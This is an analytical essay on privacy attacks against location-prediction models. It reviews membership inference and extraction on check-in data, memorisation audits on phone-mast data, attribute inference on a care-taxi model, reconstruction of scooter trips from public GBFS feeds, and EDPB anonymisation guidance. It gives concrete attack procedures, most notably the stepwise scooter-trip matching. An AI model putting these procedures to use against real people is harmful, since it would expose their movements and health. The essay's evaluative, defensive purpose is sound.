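The score is 0.06, the average for noon. That is well above the 0.0002 or so that each of the 4,556 places would get if the model spread its probability evenly. If the reference models score about 0.05 when trained on the clinic visit and 0.01 when trained without it, the visit was probably in this model's training data.

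Averaging over starting places keeps a single one, such as a pharmacy next to the clinic, from determining the result. Taking the maximum over the day serves as a guess at when the visit happened, because a model trained on a noon visit may show no trace of it when queried for eight in the morning. The maximum also raises non-members' scores, but the reference models' scores are computed the same way, so the comparison stays fair.

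The attacker doesn't have the user's real trajectory from the day of the clinic visit, so they make up 64 trajectories that include the visit and train the reference models on those. If the made-up trajectories differ a lot from the real one, the reference models will imitate the target model poorly.

### Testing for a whole day

The trajectory test asks whether a particular sequence of places and times was in the training data. The attacker has the whole sequence, so there is nothing to guess. A day with $n$ places contains $n-1$ predictions, and the score is the average probability the model gave to the place that actually came next:

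$$s = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} p(l_i \mid u, l_1,\dots,l_{i-1})$$

Here $u$ is the user and $l_i$ is the $i$-th place. The model also receives the times. If a man goes from home to a café, then to his office and then to a gym, and the model gives those three steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is their average, 0.5. Using only the last step, as directly copying LiRA would, gives 0.2 and ignores the model's predictions for the café and the office. Cai and colleagues found that the average worked better.

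An average of probabilities can hide a step that the model rates as nearly impossible. Steps of 0.75, 0.749 and 0.001 also average 0.5, although the model gives the man's trip to the gym a probability of only 0.001. A geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three probabilities, would separate the two days, at 0.43 for the earlier one and 0.08 for this one.

Someone who can run the trajectory test already knows where the person went and when, so from a positive result they learn only that the service trained on that day's movements. Cai and colleagues therefore describe the test as a tool for auditing a model against the worst case. The location test is closer to a real threat, because a stranger could run it on a list of clinics or churches, or on many places at once to map where someone spends their time.

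### Results on New York check-ins

The team tested both attacks on check-ins from New York users of two location-sharing networks:

| | Foursquare | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2012 to February 2013 | February 2009 to October 2010 |
| Users | 1,070 | 1,419 |
| Places | 4,556 | 2,559 |
| Day-long trajectories | 17,700 | 7,256 |
| Average places per trajectory | 3.6 | 4.5 |

These figures are for the cleaned data. The team had removed places and users that appeared fewer than ten times, as is usual in work on recommenders, and days with only one check-in. This probably removed many private homes and other rarely visited places, which an attacker would find most revealing.

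The attacks targeted three models. GETNext is a transformer, the design behind large language models. LSTPM combines two recurrent networks, one for long-term habits and one for short-term habits. The third model is a plain recurrent network (RNN). On Foursquare, GETNext's top prediction was right 34% of the time, LSTPM's 25% and the RNN's 24%. On Gowalla, the figures were 16%, 15% and 10%, respectively.

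Both tests beat guessing on all three models and both datasets, and the location test did better than the trajectory test. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because the models learn to predict one place at a time, while a trajectory involves several. Longer trajectories were harder to identify.

The team names the true positive rate at low false positive rates as its main measure, but it compares attack settings at a false positive rate of 10%, a hundred times the rate that Carlini and colleagues recommend. At 10%, the location test caught more than half of the members on Foursquare even with a single starting place per time of day, judging by charts whose scale starts at 50%. But an attacker who tried all 4,556 places for one user would wrongly flag about 450 of them.

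The team's data split may also inflate the location test's results. They trained on a random 80% of trajectories and took their non-members from the other 20%. If a user–place pair counts as a member whenever it occurs in any training day, non-member pairs occur only in held-out days. A place the user visited on one day has a 20% chance of being a non-member, a place visited on two days has a 4% chance, and one visited on five days has a 0.03% chance. Nearly all the non-members would then be places visited on only one day, while the members would include homes, offices and favourite cafés. A test that recognised a user's favourite places would do well without detecting whether any particular visit was in the training data. Matching members and non-members by number of visits would remove this problem.

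*Where Have You Been?* (2023), the longer preprint of the same paper, shows that both membership tests grew steadily stronger as training continued. The team trained its models for 200 passes over the data by default, so attacks on a firm's model should be weaker if it stops training earlier. The attacks also grew stronger with more reference models, which the team varied from 2 to 256.

### Extracting places and routes

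A membership test starts from a guess, such as "this user went to this clinic", whereas an extraction attack tries to get the place from the model itself. Cai and colleagues ran two extraction attacks.

To find a user's most visited place, the attacker queries the model 50 times with the user's ID, a random starting place and a midday time. The attacker then averages the 50 sets of probabilities, which cancels out most of the influence of the starting places, and guesses the places with the highest averages. Midday worked best because people check in mostly during the day.

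To find a route, the attacker starts from one place the user is known to have visited. The model then predicts the next place, and the attacker keeps the 50 most likely partial routes, extends each by one more place, and repeats until the routes have four places. This procedure is called beam search. A route counts as extracted only if it exactly matches one in the user's training data. These are the success rates on Foursquare:

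| Model | Favourite place, first guess | Favourite place, within five guesses | Four-place route, first guess | Four-place route, within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GETNext | 33.0% | 64.9% | 7.7% | 20.1% |
| LSTPM | 53.1% | 80.9% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| RNN | 26.3% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 14.8% |

On Gowalla, the attacker's first guess at a user's favourite place was right for 26.9% of GETNext's users, 42.9% of LSTPM's and 3.2% of the RNN's. Within five guesses, the attacker recovered at most 3.5% of routes from any of the models on this dataset.

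Cai and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing, which would find a favourite place about 0.04% of the time. This is a weak baseline, since an attacker with no access to the model could do better by guessing the busiest station for everyone, though no such guess would find half of all users' favourite places.

Extracting a person's favourite place worked best when the model had just finished learning and got worse as it overfitted. Route extraction kept improving during overfitting, and so did the membership tests. A favourite place is a general fact about a person that a model needs in order to predict well. A firm can therefore stop training early, pass a membership test and still reveal its users' workplaces to anyone who has their IDs.

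### An audit that compares a trajectory with similar ones

Kouam and colleagues tried to measure how much a model retains of each training trajectory, rather than testing an attack. They started from exposure, a measure that Nicholas Carlini and four co-authors proposed in 2019 for language models. A tester inserts a made-up secret, such as a random number, into the training text, then ranks it against other random numbers by the probability the trained model gives each one. Because the numbers are random, a secret that ranks near the top must have been memorised.

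Comparing a real trajectory with random sequences of places doesn't work as a test of memorisation. A random sequence might jump across the city every half hour, so any real journey would score better whether or not the model had memorised anything. Kouam and colleagues therefore compare each trajectory with realistic alternatives, in three steps.

**Abstraction.** The auditor reduces a trajectory to the pattern that the model is supposed to learn. The team defined three such patterns:

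- For location memorisation, the pattern is the sequence of movements $\Delta l_i = l_i - l_{i-1}$, which gives the distance and direction between consecutive time slots but not the places.
- For anchor-pair memorisation, it is the person's home and the typical distance to where they spend the day (or the workplace and that distance).
- For segment memorisation, it is the whole trajectory with a four-hour window blanked out.

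The auditor builds a reference set from other trajectories that have the same pattern but weren't used in training. For the first two patterns, the team sorted all trajectories into 2,000 clusters and trained the model on the most central one in each. The rest of the cluster became the reference set, with trajectories from neighbouring clusters added where needed to reach at least 100. For segments, the team made 300 copies of each trajectory and altered the window in each copy. They filled it with the same person's movements at that time on another day, the same places in a different order, or a single place throughout.

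**Scoring.** The model gives each trajectory $T$ a score $L(T)$, which is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the actual next places. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a trajectory the model finds more likely. The auditor ranks the training trajectory $T_u$ against its reference set $R$, with rank 1 for the most likely, and computes three numbers:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(T_u)$$

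$$\text{preference} = \frac{\text{rank}(T_u)}{|R|}$$

$$\text{magnitude} = L(T_u) - \text{average of } L \text{ over } R$$

Suppose the commuter's trajectory scores −0.4 and ten references score −0.3, −0.7, −0.9, −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, −1.4, −1.6, −1.8 and −2.0. Hers is the second most likely. Her exposure is $\log_2 10 - \log_2 2 = 2.3$, her preference is 2/10 = 0.2, and her magnitude is −0.4 − (−1.2) = 0.8. With natural logarithms, a magnitude of 0.8 means that the model gives each of her steps about 2.2 times the probability it typically gives a reference step.

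Exposure is exactly $-\log_2(\text{preference})$, so the two metrics carry the same information. Kouam and colleagues introduced preference because exposure depends on the size of the reference set, which ran from 100 to 144,891 trajectories, but preference depends on it too. A trajectory that ranks first among 100 has a preference of 0.01, and one that ranks first among 144,891 has a preference of 0.000007. Preference is easier to read. Magnitude adds new information because it measures how far ahead a trajectory is.

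### What the audit found

The data came from phone masts in Shanghai and Shenzhen and from YJMob100K, which contains smartphone positions in a Japanese urban area on a 500-metre grid. The team cut each person's record into three-day stretches with one place per half hour, or 144 places each. They filled empty night-time slots with the person's inferred home and empty working-hours slots with the inferred workplace, which makes people's movements look somewhat more regular than in the raw data.

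The main results are for an LSTM, a recurrent network that read 24 hours at a time, and for location memorisation:

| Dataset | Users | Places | Next-place accuracy | Median exposure | Trajectories in the most preferred tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 78,591 | 965 | 89.7% | 4.19 | 67% |
| Shanghai | 6,132 | 2,939 | 73.2% | 1.79 | 21.8% |
| YJMob100K | 99,610 | 30,785 | 18.2% | 5.64 | 88.9% |

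If training had not made the model better at predicting its training trajectories, and these were otherwise no easier to predict than their references, 10% of them would fall in the tenth that the model predicts best. Even in Shanghai, the share is twice that. The magnitude was positive for 99.4% of trajectories in Shenzhen, 87.1% in Shanghai and 99.95% in YJMob100K.

The signal was weaker for anchor pairs and mostly absent for segments. Some segments still had exposures above 5, mainly in the early morning and late evening, which Kouam and colleagues interpret as the model retaining specific habits of certain people. But an exposure of 5 means ranking in the top 3%, and about 3% of trajectories would do so by chance.

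Kouam and colleagues repeated the Shenzhen audit with six other models. The average preference ran from 0.32 for LSTPM to 0.05 for Graph-Flashback, a network that works on a map of the links between places. They conclude that small models memorise too, since Graph-Flashback represents each place with only ten numbers. Its result is odd, though, because it predicted the next place correctly only 32% of the time, against 86% or more for every other model. Its average magnitude was 469, compared with less than 3 for the others, so it must have given many reference trajectories probabilities indistinguishable from zero. This may show that the model handles unfamiliar places badly, not that it remembers its training data well.

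They also inserted one made-up trajectory into the training data and measured its exposure with the original method, comparing it against 10,000 random ones. The result was a poor guide to the exposure of real trajectories. For LSTPM it was near the low end of the range for real people, and for the LSTM it was well above most of them. A firm that audits a next-location model by inserting made-up trajectories could therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk to real users.

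### From memorisation to extraction

Kouam and colleagues tested whether trajectories with a high magnitude are also easier to extract. In one attack, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and searches for the rest, trying the most likely continuations first. The score is the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to reach the true continuation. In a second attack, the attacker knows only where a person lives, assumes the person stays at home until 06:00, and lets the model continue the day. The score is how highly the model ranks the person's true workplace between 10:00 and 18:00.

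In the Shanghai dataset, trajectories with a higher magnitude took fewer attempts, and workplaces were easier to find for people with stronger anchor-pair memorisation. Both links were weaker in the other two datasets. When the task was to find a workplace from a home, the most and least memorised groups sometimes barely differed.

We should expect some link between magnitude and how easily the search finds a trajectory, whatever the cause, because the search tries likely continuations first and magnitude rises with the trajectory's likelihood. If a person stays at home for three days, their trajectory is easy to guess, even for a model that never trained on their data.

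Kouam and colleagues did not run a membership attack. They argue that highly memorised trajectories should be easier to identify as members because both the audit and such attacks rely on unusually high likelihoods. This argument holds only if the audit's signal comes from the model having been trained on the trajectory.

### Remembered people or familiar places

Each model trained on only 2,000 trajectories, and the reference trajectories for location memorisation mostly lie in other parts of the city. Even if every training trajectory had visited ten squares that no other trajectory visited, a third of the 30,785 squares in YJMob100K would never have appeared in training. A model tends to give such squares a very low probability for any user. The commuter's trajectory could therefore outrank its references because it runs through squares that appeared in training.

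That is a leak if the model learned those squares only from her data. If it learned them from her neighbours' data, it would have ranked her trajectory just as highly without hers, and the ranking doesn't reveal that she was in the training set. The audit can't distinguish the two cases because it has no model trained without her data.

But unfamiliar places can't be the whole explanation. With only 965 places and about two training trajectories for each, Shenzhen would have had few unfamiliar places. Yet its signal was much stronger than that of Shanghai, which has three times as many places.

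The choice of training trajectories may explain part of the Shenzhen result, because the team trained on the most central trajectory in each cluster. Suppose the people in a cluster mostly stay put and each make one or two trips, at different hours. Their average movement in any half hour is close to zero, so the most central trajectory is likely to be the one with the least movement. A trajectory that hardly moves is easy to predict, so almost any model would predict it better than its references, even a model that had never trained on it.

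Kouam and colleagues offer some checks, but none resolves the issue:

- They measured the distances between training trajectories and their references, to make sure the references weren't near-copies. This rules out one problem but confirms that the references lie elsewhere.
- They point out that the error on validation data kept falling along with the training error, so the models hadn't overfitted. But they split the data by time, which probably puts the same people in both parts. The check then shows that a model predicts its own users' later movements well, not that it treats strangers equally well.
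- They report that more strongly memorised trajectories go with lower accuracy on the reference set. The definition of magnitude makes this almost inevitable, because magnitude subtracts the references' average score, so references that the model predicts badly raise it.
- They acknowledge that a model may learn popular places from many users, and leave separating this from personal memorisation to future work.

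The segment test comes closest to a proper control because its references use the same person's places. In this test, the model's preference for the real trajectory disappeared. For most trajectories, between 60% and 100% of the altered copies counted as at least as likely as the original. That fits the idea that the location results come largely from familiar places. But the test is also biased towards finding no memorisation, because about a third of the altered copies keep the person in one place for the whole four-hour window, which is easy to predict. If all of those outrank the real trajectory, the share of copies that count as at least as likely can't fall below about 34%, however well the model remembers the original.

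The auditor could build a better control with little extra compute by training a second model on a different trajectory from each cluster and ranking every trajectory in both models. If the commuter's preference is 0.05 in the model trained on her data and 0.07 in the other, she is simply easy to predict. If it is 0.05 in the first and 0.50 in the second, the first model has retained information from her data. Two models would be enough to correct the percentages for a whole dataset, but judging one person would take dozens, as in LiRA.

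### Who is most exposed

The two teams seem to disagree about which people are at risk. Cai and colleagues found that the location test worked best for places with few visitors or few check-ins within a kilometre. The trajectory test worked best for users with few check-ins, few distinct places and few or short trajectories, and for trajectories that crossed few others. Cai and colleagues conclude that unusual data is the most exposed, as with images and text.

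Kouam and colleagues found that people with regular movements are the most exposed. In Shenzhen, 9.5% of trajectories came from "routiners", who return to the same few places, and their preferences were nearly all below 0.1. Another 25.2% came from "scouters", who often explore new places, and their signals were much weaker. Across all three datasets, the signal was stronger the longer people stayed in one place and the more often they returned to places they had visited before.

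The measures differ in a way that could produce both findings. LiRA compares the same trajectory in different models, while the audit compares different trajectories in the same model. Here are invented average probabilities for two people, with a likelihood ratio that assumes a spread of 1 in log-odds:

| | Regular commuter | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Their trajectory, in models trained on it | 0.92 | 0.10 |
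| Their trajectory, in models not trained on it | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Similar people's trajectories, in the audited model | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.03 | 18 |
| Place in the audit's ranking | near the top | below average |

LiRA gives strong evidence that the explorer's data was used in training, but none for the commuter, because any model could predict the commuter's day. The audit gives the opposite result. LiRA's comparison is the relevant one for determining whether someone's data was used in training.

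But the test by Cai and colleagues may also understate the exposure of regular people. They held out single days rather than all of a person's days, so a regular person's held-out days closely resemble those in the training data. As with the commuter's pick-ups in a record-level test, the comparison then shows little, although the model may have memorized that person's routine. A user with three recorded days has few such near-copies, so the effect of a single day on the model is easier to detect. This alone could explain why users with few trajectories looked most exposed. Removing all of a regular person's days at once would change the model much more, but neither team tried it.

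The two datasets also include different kinds of users. Kouam and colleagues kept only users with at least five nearly complete days, so their dataset excludes the sparse users that Cai and colleagues worry about. People also choose to post check-ins, about four a day, while phone records show where someone is every half hour, including all night.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. A user who visits few distinct places can have fixed habits, and Cai and colleagues found that such users' routes were also the easiest to extract, which agrees with Kouam and colleagues. In Shenzhen, Kouam and colleagues found that people who travel unusually far were more strongly memorised than those in the middle, though this didn't hold in every dataset. YJMob100K, the dataset whose users move least regularly, had the strongest signal of the three. Kouam and colleagues suggest that a model falls back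 on memorising when it can't find patterns, but the many unfamiliar squares in YJMob100K could have the same effect.

The same person can also have both a rare place and a fixed routine, like a commuter who leaves a quiet suburb at seven every weekday. To find out how exposed she is, a tester would need some reference models trained with all of her days and others trained without any of them.

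## What a success rate says about one person

When an attack flags the commuter as a member, the chance that the firm really trained on her trips depends on the attack's true and false positive rates. It also depends on how likely she was to be a member before anyone ran the attack. Bayes' rule combines the three:

$$\Pr(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

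Here $\pi$ is the share of members among the people or records that the attacker might test.

Suppose a taxi firm has 20,000 customers in a city of two million people. If an attacker tests residents at random, 1% will be members, or 1,000 in every 100,000. The table compares two attacks. The first correctly classifies 60% of members and 60% of non-members. The second has the rates that Johansson and colleagues measured for LiRA on single windows of brain recordings, a TPR of 7.41% at an FPR of 0.1%.

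| | 60% right on both groups | 7.41% TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, out of 1,000 | 600 | 74 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 99,000 | 39,600 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged candidate is a member | 1.5% | 43% |
| The same chance if half the candidates are members | 60% | 98.7% |
| Average accuracy over the two groups | 60% | 53.7% |

A flag from the first attack raises the chance that the commuter is a member only from 1% to 1.5%, while a flag from the second raises it to 43%. If half the candidates are members, a person flagged by the first attack is 60% likely to be a member, and a person flagged by the second is 98.7% likely. Researchers usually test attacks on such an even split. An attacker might face that situation in practice after seeing the commuter get into a taxi without noticing which of the city's two equally large firms sent it.

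Average accuracy ranks these attacks in the wrong order because it counts a correct "non-member" as much as a correct "member". Weighting by the real mix of candidates doesn't fix this. If 1% of candidates are members, a tester who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time, while the second attack is right 98.98% of the time because its 99 false alarms outnumber its 74 hits.

The odds of membership after an attack are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 1.5 for the first attack and 74 for the second. LiRA computes such a ratio for each record, which a tester can use directly. The harbour record's ratio of about 140 raises a 1% chance of membership to 59%, while the suburb's ratio of 0.87 leaves it just below 1%. These figures depend on the accuracy of LiRA's bell curves, which are least reliable for extreme values.

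If the second attack doesn't flag someone, the attacker learns almost nothing. It misses 926 of the 1,000 members, so an unflagged candidate's chance of being a member falls only from 1% to 0.93%.

### What 20 non-members can show

Johansson and colleagues identified every patient whose brain recordings they had used to train N-HiTS, with no false positives. Each run had 20 members and 20 non-members. Even with a false positive rate of 13.9%, an attack would produce no false positives among 20 non-members 5% of the time, since $(1-0.139)^{20}\approx 0.05$. The result therefore rules out only false positive rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

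The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the attack catches every member and that its false positive rate is at the upper limit:

| Non-members tested, no false alarms | Upper limit on the FPR | Chance that a flagged person is a member, if 1% of candidates are | The same, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 7% | 88% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 25% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 77% | 99.7% |
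| 3,000 | 0.10% | 91% | 99.9% |

An attack can score perfectly on 20 members and 20 non-members and still be wrong in 93% of its accusations when members are rare. The share of members it detects is also uncertain, because an attack that misses 14% of members would still detect all 20 about once in 20 tries.

To report a TPR at an FPR of zero, researchers place the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member, which guarantees no false alarms. The finding is that all 20 members scored above it. The 14% limit still applies, and a new non-member has a one in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring higher than all 20 of the original non-members.

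Pooling the five runs gives 100 non-members and lowers the limit to 3%. Each run drew its people afresh from the same 300 patients, so some non-members probably appeared more than once. On average, the five runs would include about 88 different non-members, which raises the limit only to 3.4%. A bigger problem is that each run sets its own threshold using that run's non-members, whereas an attacker who faces one model needs a threshold chosen in advance. The 3% holds only if a single threshold would have separated the two groups in all five runs, which can't be determined from the published averages.

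LiRA identified every patient in every run with six of the seven signals the team tried, so a lucky choice of signal doesn't explain the result.

The 7.41% figure is also based on few people. Each run had 297,620 non-member windows, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 298 false alarms. Each patient contributes 14,881 heavily overlapping windows, so all 298 could come from one unusual stretch of a single patient's recording, about 2% of that patient's windows. The false positive rate for another patient could be zero or several percent.

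A taxi firm that can link trips to customers can obtain the lower limits in the table, because it can hold out the 1,000 or 3,000 people they require.

### What membership itself gives away

An attacker may learn little even from a correct guess. If a general taxi firm trained its model on the commuter's trips, the attacker can infer that she has taken a taxi, which her neighbours can already see. A stalker might want to know which firm drives her, but most people would learn nothing useful.

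Membership reveals much more if the firm takes elderly people to day care. Its passengers need help getting about, so anyone who learns that a woman is in its data learns something about her health. The attacker also starts with fewer candidates. If the firm serves 300 of the 3,000 older residents of a district, each of them has a 10% chance of being a member before the attack. That chance rises to 89% for someone flagged by the second attack in the first table.

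Knowing that someone is a member can also let an attacker learn more about them from other published information. Suppose a care provider's statistics show that all four of its female clients in one postcode who were born in 1938 use wheelchairs. An attacker who learns that a neighbour born that year is a client then also knows that she uses a wheelchair. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives a similar example with medical diagnoses in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

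### Guessing who has trouble walking

In an attribute inference attack, an attacker who knows some details about a person tries to infer a missing one. Takeuchi, Yonekura and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model for care taxis in *Evaluating Attribute Inference Risks in Urban Care Taxi Arrival Time Prediction Models*, and describe it as the first such attack on a taxi-related model.

The data covered 1,930 trips that a Japanese care provider made in October 2023. The model was a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It predicted to the minute how long a pick-up would take. Its inputs included the passenger's home coordinates, age, gender and walking ability, along with the weather and a map application's estimate of the travel time. Walking ability had five levels, from walking unaided to using a wheelchair.

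The attacker knew everything except walking ability and saw the times that the model predicted. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker took half of the attack data, for which the true walking ability was known.
2. On these records, the attacker trained a neural network to guess walking ability from the other details and the model's prediction. The training added a penalty for wrongly calling someone impaired.
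3. The network guessed whether the passenger was impaired in each record of the other half.

These are generous assumptions, since few outsiders know the walking ability of half a provider's passengers. The predictions also seem to come from the passengers' real records, including their walking ability. Someone with only the published model would have to try all five levels and wouldn't know which prediction was the real one.

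The team's main result is that the attack's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 73.0% when they augmented the travel-time model's training data as well as the attacker's. The augmentation method, SMOTE, adds artificial examples of a rare class by blending real ones. Here the rare class was people who needed a walking aid. The team concluded that augmentation could make such a travel-time model more vulnerable.

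The published rates fit a test on 511 records, 101 of them from impaired passengers, which gives these counts:

| Augmented data | Records flagged as impaired | Correctly flagged | Impaired records missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 305 | 61 (20.0%) | 40 | 44.4% |
| Attacker's only | 143 | 23 (16.1%) | 78 | 61.3% |
| Attacker's and model's | 57 | 10 (17.5%) | 91 | 73.0% |
| No attack, always answer "not impaired" | 0 | none | 101 | 80.2% |

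Always guessing the most common class is more accurate than the attack in every setting. The attack's accuracy rose because it flagged fewer people as impaired, and four in five records are from unimpaired passengers. The more accurate version found only 10 of the 101 impaired records, down from 23.

Picking records at random would find an impaired passenger 19.8% of the time, and none of the three attacks did noticeably better with the records it flagged. In the 73.0% case, the attack flagged 9.9% of the impaired records and 11.5% of the others. A flag should therefore slightly lower the attacker's estimate of the chance that the passenger is impaired, although a gap this small could be due to chance.

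Takeuchi and colleagues say that the attack's overall success stayed low and that they found no strong link between walking ability and the other features. Their results don't support the further claim that augmentation made the model more vulnerable, nor do they show that the model is safe.

A more useful result for the provider is that the model predicted new trips better without walking ability, a sensitive detail, as an input. Its average error on those trips was 3.1 minutes without it and 3.5 minutes with it. On the training trips, adding walking ability reduced the error from 2.9 minutes to 2.3. The team takes this as a sign that the input helps, but the pattern looks like overfitting.

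### Leakage and ordinary inference

Even if the attack had worked, the provider would need to know whether the guesses came from the passengers' own records. Take an 88-year-old woman, and suppose that 45% of women her age use a walking aid. An attacker who knows her age can already guess with that much confidence. Now suppose the attacker also knows how long her pick-ups take, and uses the model to work out which walking ability fits those times best:

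| What the attacker uses | Confidence that she uses a walking aid |
|---|---|
| Her age alone | 45% |
| Her pick-up times and a model trained without her records | 60% |
| Her pick-up times and a model trained on her records | 90% |

The first 15 points of improvement come from what the model learned about other passengers, namely that people with walking aids take longer to reach the taxi. The attacker could use this to make the same inference about any woman whose pick-up times they knew, even one who had never used the service. The last 30 points come from her own records, and only these count as leakage of her data. The first 15 may still harm her, but removing her records wouldn't prevent that.

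To separate these effects, a tester needs a stronger baseline than always guessing the most common class. The simplest addition is to train the same attack network without the model's predictions. If it does equally well, the predictions didn't help the attacker. The next step is to repeat the attack against models trained without the person's records, as LiRA does with its reference models. Takeuchi and colleagues reported neither comparison.

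An attack can look successful even if the model reveals nothing. A day-care passenger usually travels several times a month. If her trips fell into both halves of the data, the attacker could look up her home coordinates in the first half and read off her walking ability without using the travel-time model. A fair test would keep all of one person's trips in the same half.

The EDPB makes the same distinction in its draft guidelines. In its example, a bank uses anonymised loan records to learn that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, then applies this to a new applicant who was never in the data. The bank's conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but it doesn't make the loan records personal data. To tell the cases apart, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, with and without the person's records, and checking whether the inference works only when they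 are included. For a trained model, that means training it again without those records.

### What public data shows without the model

The attacker may not need a model, because many scooter and bike operators publish a live feed of available vehicles so that navigation apps can show people where to find one. In *Precision Leads Recalling You! Improved Location Privacy for Shared Mobility Services*, Das and Nicklas (2026) reconstructed trips from such feeds in Brussels and in Bamberg, a German university town.

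A scooter disappears from the feed when someone rents it and reappears when the ride ends. The rules of the common feed format, GBFS, require operators to give each vehicle a new random ID after every trip, which should prevent anyone from linking the two events. But the feeds also give each scooter's coordinates to six decimal places, about 11 centimetres, and its remaining range in metres. Das and Nicklas used these details instead of the ID:

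1. They recorded the feed every six minutes in Brussels throughout September 2024, and every ten minutes in Bamberg for a week in April 2025.
2. In each snapshot they looked for scooters whose remaining range was rare, meaning that fewer than ten vehicles shared it.
3. When such a scooter disappeared, they searched later snapshots for newly parked scooters with less range.
4. They discarded candidates that were too far away to reach in the time at about 10 km/h, or whose loss of range didn't fit the distance.
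5. If one candidate remained, they recorded the two places as the start and end of a trip.

In one example, two scooters that each had 10,219 metres of range left disappeared between 10:00 and 10:20. One had two possible destinations, 1.7 km and 5.8 km away. The drop in range was too small for the longer ride, so the researchers chose the nearer one.

They report finding a single match for 82.91% of trips in Brussels and 80% in Bamberg. The Brussels figure doesn't fit their own counts, since 85,575 matched trips out of the 135,697 they used for checking is 63%, though even that means most trips were exposed. They could check the Brussels matches because some vehicles there had kept the same ID after a trip, against the rules. Bamberg had no such vehicles, so the 80% is how often the method produced an answer, and nobody knows how often that answer was right.

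The method finds vehicle trips but doesn't identify the riders. To link a trip to a person, the attacker must know something else, such as who lives near the starting point. This is easiest where scooters are scarce. Parts of Bamberg had fewer than five at busy times and sometimes only one. The team found trips there that repeated on weekday mornings and went the opposite way in the evenings, but couldn't tell whether the same people made them.

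Publishing less precise data cut the share of trips that Das and Nicklas could reconstruct from about 83% to 3%. They rounded the coordinates to about 110 metres, replaced exact times with parts of the day and rounded down the remaining range. However, they used the same reconstruction method before and after, and an attacker who knew about the rounding might adapt to it.

For an operator with such a feed, the feed itself is a greater risk than the demand model that a membership test examines. Anyone who recorded the feed can count the trips in each square and hour, which is most of what the model learned from. They can also link the start and end of many trips, which the counts leave out. The model matters more to an attacker who didn't record the feed at the time. The feed shows only the present, so someone who wasn't recording in September can't get that month's trips from it later, but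 a model trained on those trips may still carry traces of them.

A taxi firm usually publishes no such feed, so an attacker would have to follow the commuter or watch her street. What the attacker could learn that way is still a useful baseline. Someone who already knows that she leaves home by taxi at seven every weekday gains little from a forecast of "low" for her square at that hour.

### The legal meaning of a successful test

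The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. A taxi firm that can show its model is anonymous may therefore share it without applying the GDPR to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board addressed trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued at the request of the Irish regulator.

It concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model's parameters.

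The EDPB applies this standard to "any data subject", so an average over all customers isn't enough. Under the 2026 draft guidelines, an attack can succeed by identifying a single individual in a large dataset if the attacker knows which guess to trust. In the EDPB's example, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which guess is right, so the attack doesn't count as a success.

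The EDPB asks whether the result is reliable enough for someone to single out a person and treat them differently. The Bayes calculation addresses this question, although the EDPB gives no number. A 1.5% chance is surely too low, and 98.7% is surely high enough. A 43% chance is harder to judge. It would be useless as proof that the commuter is a customer, but a fraudster could call all 173 flagged people, pretending to be their taxi firm, and 74 of them would be customers.

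Membership inference appears in both documents. The guidelines give the example of a supposedly anonymous rowing club dataset from which someone can infer that a man called Alex is a member. By the same reasoning, a model that reveals who uses a care-transport provider would not count as anonymous. But a test that identifies a cell-hour record as part of a demand model's training data reveals something about the commuter only if someone can link that record to her.

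Drivers may have a stronger claim than passengers that the data relates to them. The EDPB gives taxi location data as an example of information that relates to people because of how it affects them. A firm may collect the data to plan better routes, but the data also shows how drivers perform and when they take breaks.

A successful attack isn't conclusive on its own. Under the draft, it leads to further analysis of whether the inference concerns an identifiable person, depends on that person's records and could affect them. A failed attack is even less conclusive, because the 2024 opinion treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks the firm tried. Regulators may also accept lighter testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

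Firms must document all this. The opinion suggests recording who tested the model, when and how, along with the results and the ratio of training data to parameters. CC-Net's ratio would raise questions because the model has more than 100 parameters for every training record. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the firm took effective measures, it may conclude that the firm has failed to meet its obligations, even if no one has attacked the model.

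The draft guidelines also make anonymity depend on who holds the data. They take account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, EDPS v SRB, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. A forecaster could be anonymous for a city that receives only the file, but personal data for the taxi firm, which still has the trips. The firm can't rely on a contract that forbids the city to attack the model, because the EDPB treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. The EDPB also warns against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. Its list of possible attackers includes partners, colleagues and neighbours, the people most likely to know when the commuter leaves home.

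The EDPB opened the draft guidelines for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They update advice from 2014, and firms that assessed a dataset under the old advice don't have to reassess it.

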